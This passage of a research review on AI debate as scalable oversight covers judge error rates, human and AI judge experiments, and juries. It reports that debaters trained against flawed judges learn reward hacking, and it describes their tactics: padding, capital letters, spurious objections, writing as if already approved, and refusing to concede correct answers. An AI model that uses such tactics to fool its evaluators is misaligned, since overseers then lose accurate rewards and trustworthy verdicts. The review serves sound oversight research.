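Research on automatic checkers supports the idea that an error does damage when a system can exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews studies of models trained on rewards from such checkers and concludes that systematic errors behave much like noise if the model cannot exploit them for reward. In one study, faulty tests for short programming problems let some wrong programs pass. This inflated the rewards during training, but accuracy on new problems did not change, and the share of wrong programs among those that passed did not grow over 800 training steps. In another study,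 a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, and the models learned to answer in Chinese. None of this research involved debate, so it doesn't show how easily a debater would find a human judge's errors.

A judge's reliability in debate therefore depends on two quantities. The average error is the mean of e(q) over some distribution of questions. The worst reachable error is the highest e(q) among the leaves that a debater can reach against a competent opponent. Both may be 1% if the noise is uniform, but if errors are stable, the worst reachable error may be 100% even when the average is 1%. Testing a judge on randomly chosen questions estimates only the average. The error rate in real debates could be anywhere up to the worst reachable error, and could even be below the average if honest debaters steer better than dishonest ones.

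Buhl and colleagues have no good way to tell where the judging fails, so they assume that each remaining mistake leads to the worst possible outcome. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* proposes measuring how much one can alter the judge before the winner changes.

### Whether an honest opponent can correct the judge

In the cases so far, each ruling was fixed before the debate began. But if debaters can speak to the judge, an honest debater can point out an error before the judge makes it. For routine 700, the input to H would include Bob's remark that the log is outside the protected store.

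*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debates could be unbiased even with a biased judge, if the judge is willing to adjust once a debater reveals the bias. Irving and colleagues similarly argue that if one debater manipulates the judge, the other can win by exposing it. The threat of exposure may also discourage lying. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a strong norm against lying developed, though with some leniency. According to the paper, penalising exposed lies should become more useful as debaters get stronger.

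Some evidence suggests that opponents correct human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate raised the share of people with the right answer from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. In the example with 1,024 leaves, corrections would have to be far more reliable than that. If Alice's explanations removed 90% of the judge's errors, the error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and Bob would still have a 64% chance of finding a leaf that the judge gets wrong. To lower the rate to 0.005%, her explanations would have to remove 99.5% of the errors.

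Some judges may resist correction. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a judge with strong confirmation bias who welcomes misleading evidence and rejects any explanation of why it is wrong. Debate would then amplify the bias, because the best strategy would be to play to it.

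A judge may also be given a correction and fail to use it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 24 debates in which its strongest AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had ruled wrongly. Twelve came from a logical reasoning test, and in 11 of these the judge's own faulty logic caused the mistake. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. Newer models are much better at this kind of problem, but they could make the same error on questions that are hard for them.

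According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, exploiting a judge's blind spots seems considerably easier to learn than convincing the judge of the true solution after an opponent has given a flawed derivation. When the judge is right about a leaf, a dishonest debater can also imitate a correction by claiming that the judge has fallen for a bias. A judge who has learned to distrust first impressions may then give up a correct answer.

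Sometimes the rules prevent the honest debater from showing the evidence that would refute a lie. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time, and its mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits. Two debaters then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Accuracy rose to 88.9%, but the lies that still succeeded were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The likely reason is that debaters could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit, so an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

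## What experiments show about human judges

Most experiments with human judges measure how often people pick the right side after following a whole debate. By that measure, debate often helps, though judges also make mistakes that a debater could learn to predict. The proofs about debate depend instead on the judge's error rate on single atomic claims.

### Accuracy after a whole debate

The earliest result came from *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), which gave people limited access to a passage, showed them arguments and counter-arguments about the possible answers, and let them abstain if they were unsure. Seeing the arguments did not make them more accurate.

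Two later studies used longer debates and had better results. Their questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read, while the judges saw only short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, most of the debaters came from a university debate team, and judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead, the figures were 78% and 80%, too small a difference to show which worked better. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger AI debaters, which drafted 16 versions of each argument and submitted the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% without help.

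These judges were not typical, because Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21, partly based on how well they agreed with one another. Selecting for agreement would not screen out a shared bias. The hidden story also favoured debate, because the debaters knew things the judge did not and could prove them with genuine quotations. Carro and colleagues note that in later work without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting AI judges answer directly, although their own human judges did improve in that setting.

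The judges in the 2023 study also started with almost no opinion, initially giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people had already made up their minds. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 judges with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each judge answered true or false, followed three rounds of argument with a chance to ask questions, and then answered again. Two copies of GPT-4o argued in each debate, and one copy argued in each consultancy. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

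Most of debate's advantage came from the mainstream judges. Debate raised their accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. The sceptics improved either way, reaching 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy. That difference may be due to chance. The paper's main text gives p = 0.2, although a figure caption gives p < 0.01.

Debate seems to have worked partly by helping judges keep correct answers. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. When a lone consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time.

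About 30% of verdicts after a debate were still wrong, and judges were poor at telling which ones. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancies and 0.231 after debates, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always stating 50% confidence.

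### Rhetoric that shifts the verdict

The debaters in these studies chose how to argue, so it is hard to isolate what misled the judges. Liu and colleagues instead varied the rhetoric themselves. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had two AI debaters accuse different suspects. One accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent character whom readers most often thought guilty. Each debater presented favourable facts, argued its case, and then rebutted the other's.

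The researchers produced one plain debate for each of four stories, then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to use one of four techniques. The anchoring rewrites organised the later speeches around the facts in the opening. The verbosity rewrites used far more words and detail than the argument needed, and the jargon rewrites used legal or forensic language. The fallacy rewrites relied on one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as presenting two options as the only ones. Half of the rewrites helped the truthful side and half helped the false side. There were two rewrites for each combination of story, technique and side, which made 64 manipulated debates in addition to the four plain ones.

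Across the 369 judges, the techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effect was 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None of these effects was statistically significant alone, since only 72 to 76 people saw each technique, and there was no evidence that the techniques differed in strength. The verbose versions also included an extra supporting reason, so judges who preferred them may not have been responding to length alone.

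The raw figures show where the 8.6 points come from:

| Debate | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side used a technique | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker used one | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker used one | 149 | 49.7% |

The estimate is half the gap between the last two rows. The statistical model behind it assumes a technique helps both speakers equally, but in this sample only the second speaker gained. First speakers who used a technique did slightly worse than first speakers in plain debates. With only 72 judges in the plain debates, that could easily be chance. It could also mean that the techniques mainly cancelled an advantage the first speaker already had.

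Judges named the right culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always spoke second in the other two. The result would look the same if the second pair of stories was harder. Among the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy varied widely by story, at 72% and 66% in the first pair and 51% and 29% in the second. To separate order from difficulty, researchers would have to run every story in both orders.

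Overall accuracy across the two groups was about 52%, barely better than chance. Accuracy was about the same in the plain debates, because the techniques helped the truthful side as often as the false one. The damage would depend on which side used the techniques more. If only dishonest debaters used them, a shift of 8.6 points would lower accuracy to about 43%.

Noticing the manipulation did not make judges more accurate. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly identified the side that had used a technique. These judges chose that side less often than other judges did (48% against 63%), but their verdicts were correct about as often (52% against 51%) because that side was often telling the truth. Debating experience did not help either, and the most confident judges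 were right less than half the time.

Judges who based their decision on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, but nearly all the judges who used physical evidence had read one of the two easier stories. The difference was clearest in a story about a stolen necklace, where the clue was a set of heel marks in a carpet. In that story, judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others.

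The researchers used six AI models as judges to screen the manipulated debates, replacing any debate that failed to move at least one model in the intended direction or that moved any of them the other way. The 8.6-point shift therefore doesn't describe the effect of the average wordy or jargon-filled speech. A debater trained on human verdicts would also keep the tactics that work, but it would have many more attempts and feedback from humans instead of AI judges, so the shift could be larger in training.

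However, the experiment removed one of debate's defences. Because the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, the opponent could rebut the substance of an argument but could not point out that the rewritten version was padded or fallacious. The original case for debate depends heavily on opponents exposing such flaws. Repeating the experiment with opponents who can respond to the rewritten speeches would show how much of the shift remains.

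Judges gave all of these verdicts on whole debates. Of the effects Liu and colleagues measured, those of jargon and misleading framing are the most likely to also arise from the wording of a leaf claim.

### Deferring to the AI's answer

Judges may also favour an answer just because an AI system gave it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) first reanalyses an influential 2022 experiment in which people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. These results count against the view the experiment had seemed to support, that people can extract the truth from an unreliable model by questioning it closely.

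Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they did not. This can produce a higher score than the person or the model would get alone, even if the person never checks the model's answers. For example, if a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right about 70% of the others, together they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%. But once the model knows everything the person knows, the person adds nothing and catches none of the model's mistakes. The reanalysis does not prove that people did this, since harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations. The pattern was also absent from the reading comprehension half of the data, where time limits kept people from reading the full stories and so from knowing the answers themselves.

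In the first of two new experiments, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them also read an AI-written argument for each option, in effect a one-turn debate. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it did significantly worse, at 69%. Those who also read the arguments reached 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

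The main experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they first stated how likely each option was, then saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4.

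The lists did not improve final accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. People would have scored about the same by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Domain experts later judged that only 39% of the suggested questions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer in the cases where GPT-4 was wrong.

After doing research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. That can be a reasonable inference in a single case, since finding no objection is some evidence for the answer. But averaged over many wrong answers, someone who weighed the evidence correctly would lose confidence. The rise suggests that participants gave too much weight to material that was merely consistent with the answer. Their research still had some value, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers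 than for right ones. GPT-4 was also wrong on only 12 questions, so the online material about those may have been unusually misleading.

Participants in both experiments judged whole answers, and neither experiment included a debate with replies. The experiments are relevant to debate mainly because of their baseline, a strong model giving its own best answer. That is much harder to beat than the baseline in the earlier studies, where debate beat a consultant who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten the stronger baseline with human judges and a frontier model.

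### Judges and doctors

Hiring professionals would not remove these problems. *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007), cited by Liu and colleagues, documented that court judges rely on quick, intuitive thinking and proposed checklists and structured lists of factors to counter it. According to Liu and colleagues, such aids have made rulings vary less across judges, though that alone would not remove a shared bias. Doctors also miss errors in their own field. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a clinician reviewed AI-written solutions to difficult medical questions and correctly identified the error in only 34% of the flawed ones. Several clinicians had contributed to the answer key, so part of this gap may be disagreement among doctors rather than one doctor's error.

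### From verdicts on debates to errors on leaves

Judges in the 2023 study were right after 84% of debates, but their error rate on leaf claims could be well above or well below 16%. It could be lower because some wrong verdicts weren't the judge's fault. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 13% the question itself was faulty. Some mistakes did come from the judge, who missed a clear argument by the honest side in 38% of these debates and followed a false intuition in 29%. A debate could fall into more than one of these categories.

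The leaf error rate could also be higher, because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. If judges guess whenever they fail to follow a debate, 84% accuracy means they failed to follow 32% of the debates. Judges can also reject a false answer for a bad reason. Recchia and colleagues point out that oversight researchers have mostly scored the verdict and much less often checked whether the judge found the real flaw.

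The research organisation Ought (2020) came closest to measuring errors on single claims. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. People who had not read the review then judged one step at a time, without seeing the other steps. They decided either whether some quotations supported a subclaim or whether the subclaims, if true, established the main claim. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step. The analysis covered 49 such arguments and 2,722 judgements, including some on shorter versions of the same arguments.

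The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and they leaned towards "true" (a negative criterion, in signal detection terms). For most steps their average rating was above 50%, even when the claim was false. Ought tried to offset this by scoring each step with one of the lowest ratings it received. Under one such rule, nine of the 25 false claims still passed, and 12 of the 24 true ones failed. Judges usually passed false claims because they didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. Other cut-offs raised accuracy to 69%, but Ought chose them after seeing the results.

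The arguments had about four steps each, and half of the true ones failed. If steps fail independently, roughly 15% of the steps in true arguments failed. The proofs' target for the program with 1,024 routines was about 0.005%, or 3,000 times lower. The 15% is an imprecise estimate of judge error, because the scoring rule was deliberately strict and Ought attributed most of the failures partly to experts who had chosen poor claims or supported them badly. However, more steps would have failed if a debater had been steering judges towards the ones they were likely to get wrong.

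The material in *FindTheFlaws* would allow a larger test. Experts labelled each sentence in AI-written solutions about law, surgery and Lojban as correct or flawed, and the surgery set alone has 2,383 labelled sentences. A sentence is about the size of a leaf claim, although its meaning may depend on the sentences before it. The evaluations leave out sentences on which most experts could not agree on a label, and a dishonest debater would probably choose claims of that kind.

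A direct test of leaf error would need known answers at the leaves, debaters who try hard to win, and judges who see only the leaf. In the password example, researchers could plant leaks in some programs and leave others clean, so they would know the correct ruling on every routine. The debaters would study past rulings and then steer new debates under the recursive rules, and a judge would see and rule on only the final routine. The same judges would also rule on randomly chosen routines, and the difference between the two error rates would measure how much steering increases error. Researchers could separate noise from bias by giving some routines to the same judge twice and to several judges.

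No published study appears to have measured how often human judges err when they see only a final claim that competing debaters have narrowed the dispute to. Ought's judges saw single steps, but no debaters competed to choose them. In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, debaters did compete to narrow the dispute, but the judges could read more than the final claims.

The number of rulings a test needs depends on which error rate it is meant to bound. If judges make no mistakes in n independent rulings, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate under 0.005% on random leaves would therefore take about 60,000 rulings without a mistake, and an answer key with an error rate at least that low. With steered leaves, 60 rulings without a mistake on debates with a dishonest side would show that dishonesty wins less than 5% of the time. But that result would hold only for debaters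 no better at finding the judge's mistakes than the ones in the test.

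## What happens when debaters are trained against a flawed judge

The judge's verdict alone determines the debaters' reward, so training reinforces whatever wins. If a false argument wins because the judge made a mistake, the debater becomes more likely to use that argument again. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its reward without doing the intended task, and judge hacking when it does so by exploiting a judge's errors.

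This process can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose a debater has to defend false claims. Its ordinary arguments fool the judge 10% of the time, but one attempt in a hundred uses a wording that fools the judge 90% of the time. At first, the judge is wrong 10.8% of the time overall. If each round of training makes every kind of argument more or less common in proportion to how often it wins, then after four rounds more than 98% of the debater's attempts use the wording, and the judge is wrong 89% of the time. The error rate rises because training selects arguments that fool the judge, not because the judge gets worse. Real training changes the mix of arguments in smaller steps, but in the same direction.

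An opponent can prevent this by learning to expose the wording, so that it stops working on the judge. But the same judge rewards the opponent, so the opponent may find a trick of its own first.

### Training with no opponent

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how far this goes without an opposing debater. Wang trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, using AI judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the smaller model under three of the judges. The last column starts from a cut-off at which each judge accepted 80% of correct solutions before training.

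| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct | Wrong answers that passed the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 43% → 99% |

After training, even the best of these judges was almost three times as likely to pass a wrong answer. A test before training would have found that it passed 16% of wrong answers, which was accurate only for the answers the model was producing then.

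Wang also trained both models on the true answers. This improved the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points but gave the smaller one no detectable gain. The judge's errors therefore caused the falls to 25% and 2%, but they don't explain why the smaller model failed to improve. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, the better a judge was at telling right answers from wrong ones, the less deeply training fooled it. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they supervised, so a judge can be hacked even when it isn't the weaker model.

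### Debate training on mathematics problems

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, is the fullest test of whether an opponent helps. It used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both debaters. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays unchanged. The judge can solve about 67% of the problems itself. Alice's accuracy starts slightly below that but soon passes it. The judge rules eight times on each debate. If six rulings favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

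In the baseline, Alice trains against the same judge without Bob. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it, fell steadily. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because if 73% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 73% of the time. Alice learned to write as if the judge had already approved her work, and the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

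With Bob present, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of collapsing. The peak was also higher, at 74.7% versus 72.6% in the baseline. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small and comes from four debate runs and three baseline runs, and the researchers consider the lasting accuracy more important. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop baseline training.

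The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. This judge was fooled faster during training, but letting Alice reply to Bob offset much of the damage. With that extra turn, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been under the normal judge without the extra turn.

In another experiment, which used only a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. The researchers suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while the mathematics differs. If so, debaters may be able to exploit the judge on a leaf claim they never met in training, using a trick they learned on other claims.

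### How critics hack the judge

These results depended on keeping Bob's critiques between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to the researchers' post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

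A word limit removes one way of exploiting the judge, but it may leave critiques too short to explain a subtle error. Debaters also still have an incentive to exploit the judge. Even with the limit, Bob relied partly on capital letters, quibbles about the wording of problems and demands that the judge rule against Alice. The researchers had told him in most runs to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded. Rewards also taught Alice to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before.

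Bob's tricks are tolerable up to a point, because developers would deploy only the model that writes Alice's first answer and discard the critiques. Suppose harsh critiques make the judge reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. Alice still wins four times as often with a correct solution as with a wrong one, so training still pushes her towards correct ones. But if Bob gets the judge to reject every solution, Alice's reward no longer depends on being right, and she learns nothing useful.

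A concurrent experiment seems to have stayed within that limit. Carro and colleagues cite it as a case in which training against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics while the debaters learned to hack the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes the experiment's critic as winning with spurious objections. The DeepMind researchers point out that the experiment used easier problems, nearly all of which its model could already solve. They think this led the experimenters to limit the model's reasoning artificially. The experiment's gains may therefore be a poor guide to results on problems that a model has not yet learned to solve.

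A better judge would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that harmless padding swayed both weaker and stronger AI judges, though the score for this bias fell from 0.547 for a small model to roughly 0.13 for much stronger ones. Carefully designed rewards do not guarantee honest play either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou matched their rewards to a theory of how debate should work, but their trained debaters still settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the model evaluating them.

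Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated the effect of training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the strongest critiques made no detectable difference. In DeepMind's early experiments, by contrast, an untrained critic was no better than no critic. Arcadia's main experiments covered only 28 questions. Selecting among ready-made answers also can't reveal a trick that a model learns over thousands of problems, so a fixed critic may be good enough only until Alice learns what it overlooks.

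### When a critic helps a weak judge

An opponent is useful only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge uses that knowledge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested both requirements on programming and logic problems, using five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In the debates, a critic could agree or disagree with the proposer's answer. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

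Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. This kind of improvement is more valuable for training because the debater is rewarded when the judge accepts a wrong answer.

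In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also did less checking once a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts that reviewers examined, one judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added mathematics problems and described the requirement as a minimum level of judge capability.

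The experiment involved no training, and its critics were free to agree with a correct answer. Bob's record at DeepMind suggests that critics might stop doing so after training if they are rewarded only when an answer is rejected. A developer who finds before training that the critic is better informed than the judge would therefore need to check again after training whether the judge still benefits from the critic.

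### Judge models and their two sources of error

The DeepMind researchers consider it impractical for people to judge task attempts that can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They expect current AI models to judge the training of the next generation. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they give people the job of designing the rules, auditing the results and improving the protocol. If developers applied recursive debate at this scale, most leaf rulings would come from the kind of judge model that Irving and colleagues suggested, trained to predict human verdicts.

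Such a model can go wrong by copying a human mistake or by failing to predict a correct human ruling. Suppose people are wrong on a share h of leaf claims and the model disagrees with them on a share m. If the disagreements fall independently of the human errors, the model's error rate on yes-or-no questions is

h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)

With h = 10% and m = 5%, this comes to 14%. A developer who compares the model with people would see 95% agreement, which does not measure the human errors the model has copied.

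Imitation can also remove the noise in human rulings or turn it into systematic error. Suppose that 40% of people misjudge one leaf and 60% misjudge another. A model that always gives the most common human ruling will be right every time about the first leaf and wrong every time about the second. At the second leaf, a dishonest debater would win 60% of the time with a panel of people but every time with the model. If the model instead reports a 60% probability of a ruling in the debater's favor, and the debater receives that probability as its reward, the incentive is the same as with the panel.

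Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) built a judge of this kind in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained GPT-4-Turbo on human rulings from the two earlier studies with hidden science-fiction stories, in which people had misjudged some debates. Before this training, the model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. After it, the model's stated confidence was a better guide to its accuracy, and they used that confidence as the reward.

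Training a smaller model to win debates before this judge raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training it as a consultant brought no improvement. GPT-4o, a different model, then judged the same systems. Debaters that did well with one judge also did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned what persuaded one judge, while the debaters had learned to quote more evidence from the story. The high correlation doesn't rule out shared errors, which are fairly likely because both judges come from the same company.

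Debaters can exploit both human errors and a judge model's errors in imitating humans, but developers can correct only the imitation errors by collecting more human rulings. A judge model learns from debates that took place before the debaters were trained, so its predictions may become less accurate as the debaters change their style. Human rulings on the new debates would show where people and the model disagree, but wouldn't expose a false claim that both accept. A judge model also makes human errors easier to find, since debaters can try far more arguments on it than any group of people could read.

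### From checkable mathematics to contested claims

Experiments with AI judges on questions with known answers can show that a training loop amplifies a judge's errors and that an opponent can slow this down. Neither effect is specific to mathematics. Human judges can also be misled. Arnesen and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead evaluators when the task is complex.

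The size of the effect, and even its direction, may not carry over to people. When Carro and colleagues showed AI judges debates on scientific and technological topics, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be due to chance. Their human judges started with far lower accuracy and improved by more than GPT-5.2 did. People may also have defences that a frozen judge lacks. They may grow suspicious after seeing the same trick 50 times, whereas DeepMind's judge retained nothing from earlier debates. However, Liu and colleagues found that people who noticed bias in a debate judged it no more accurately.

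Mathematics also makes it unusually easy for an honest debater to expose an error, because Bob can point to a false equation and the judge can recalculate it. In a dispute over whether a policy was fair or a medical study was well designed, assessing the objection may require judgement, and the judge may find it hard to tell a fluent reply from a sound one. The DeepMind researchers expect AI judges to find persuasive but wrong arguments harder to detect in such cases.

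For tasks without an answer key, the DeepMind researchers suggest measuring accuracy against the verdicts of a stronger AI judge that is kept out of training. This would reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge. But if both judges have learned the same mistake from people, they will approve the same false claims, and the measured accuracy will rise as the debaters learn to make those claims.

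## Asking again and asking several judges

Mistakes that vary from one answer to the next are the easiest to remove, because a company can collect more answers. It can put the same leaf claim to one judge several times, or to several judges once each, and take the majority answer. Several judges whose rulings are combined form a jury. According to *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the procedure that consults the human oracle has access only to the oracle's answers, so it has to sample enough of them to compensate for the noise.

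### How many rulings a majority needs

Suppose that each of k rulings is wrong with the same probability p, that p is below one half, and that the rulings are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then limits the chance that the majority is wrong:

P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2k(½ − p)²)

The chance falls exponentially as k grows, but how fast it falls depends on the square of ½ − p, the judge's margin over a coin toss. If the margin halves, the company needs four times as many rulings. To push the error below 0.1%, the bound asks for these numbers:

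| Error rate of one ruling (p) | Rulings (k) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22 |
| 30% | 87 |
| 45% | 1,382 |
| 49% | 34,539 |

The bound is conservative. An exact calculation shows that 55 rulings are enough at an error rate of 30%, and about 950 at 45%. The number needed still climbs steeply as the error rate approaches one half, and a debater can exploit this without finding any question that most judges get wrong. If Bob steers the debate towards leaves on which 49% of rulings are wrong, a jury of 87 will still be wrong about 43% of the time.

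When mistakes are rarer, a small jury can make a large difference. In the program with 1,024 routines and no leaks, the judge's error rate had to be about 0.005% per leaf to keep Bob's chance of finding an opening under 5%. Suppose each judge has a 10% chance of being wrong about any given routine, independently of the other judges and the other routines. Against a single judge, Bob is almost certain to find a routine he can exploit. A fixed jury of 15 would be wrong about a given routine only 0.003% of the time, and Bob's chance of finding an opening anywhere in the program would be about 3%.

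Asking one of these judges the same question 15 times would not help, because repetition removes only random error. With human judges, it may not remove even that, because people can remember their earlier answers.

### When most judges are wrong

The Marquis de Condorcet published the first theorem about majority verdicts in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it assumes a majority vote between two options by voters who are competent and independent. If each of these voters has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

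The theorem also works in reverse. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) points out that if voters are even slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the majority's accuracy approaches zero as the number of voters grows. If 60% of judges are wrong about a question, a judge picked at random is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 judges about 25% of the time, and a majority vote of 87 about 3%.

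Whether voting helps therefore depends on the error rate for the particular question, not on the average. Suppose 10% of judges misjudge each of 1,014 harmless routines, and 60% misjudge each of the other ten, perhaps because those routines call functions with misleading names. The average error rate is 10.5%. A jury of 87 reduces it to about 0.9%, so in a test on randomly chosen routines the jury would appear to work very well. But if Bob can steer the debate to one of the ten, he wins 60% of the time with a single judge and 97% of the time with the jury. The jury also makes it easier for him to learn about the ten routines in training, because a move that nearly always wins stands out more than one that wins slightly more often than not.

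A company could require two-thirds of the jury to accept a claim before upholding it. If 60% of judges wrongly accept a false leaf, a jury of 87 would then uphold it about 12% of the time instead of 97%. But a true leaf that only 60% of judges accept would fail about 88% of the time, and a dishonest Bob could look for such leaves. As with a single judge's criterion, a stricter rule protects against one debater at the expense of the other.

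Another option is to give better judges more weight. For independent judges, the best weight is log(a / (1 − a)), where a is the judge's probability of being right. Abramowitz and colleagues give an example with five experts, three of whom are right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. With the best weights, the 90% expert outvotes the other four combined, so the group is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% under a simple majority. A judge who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other side.

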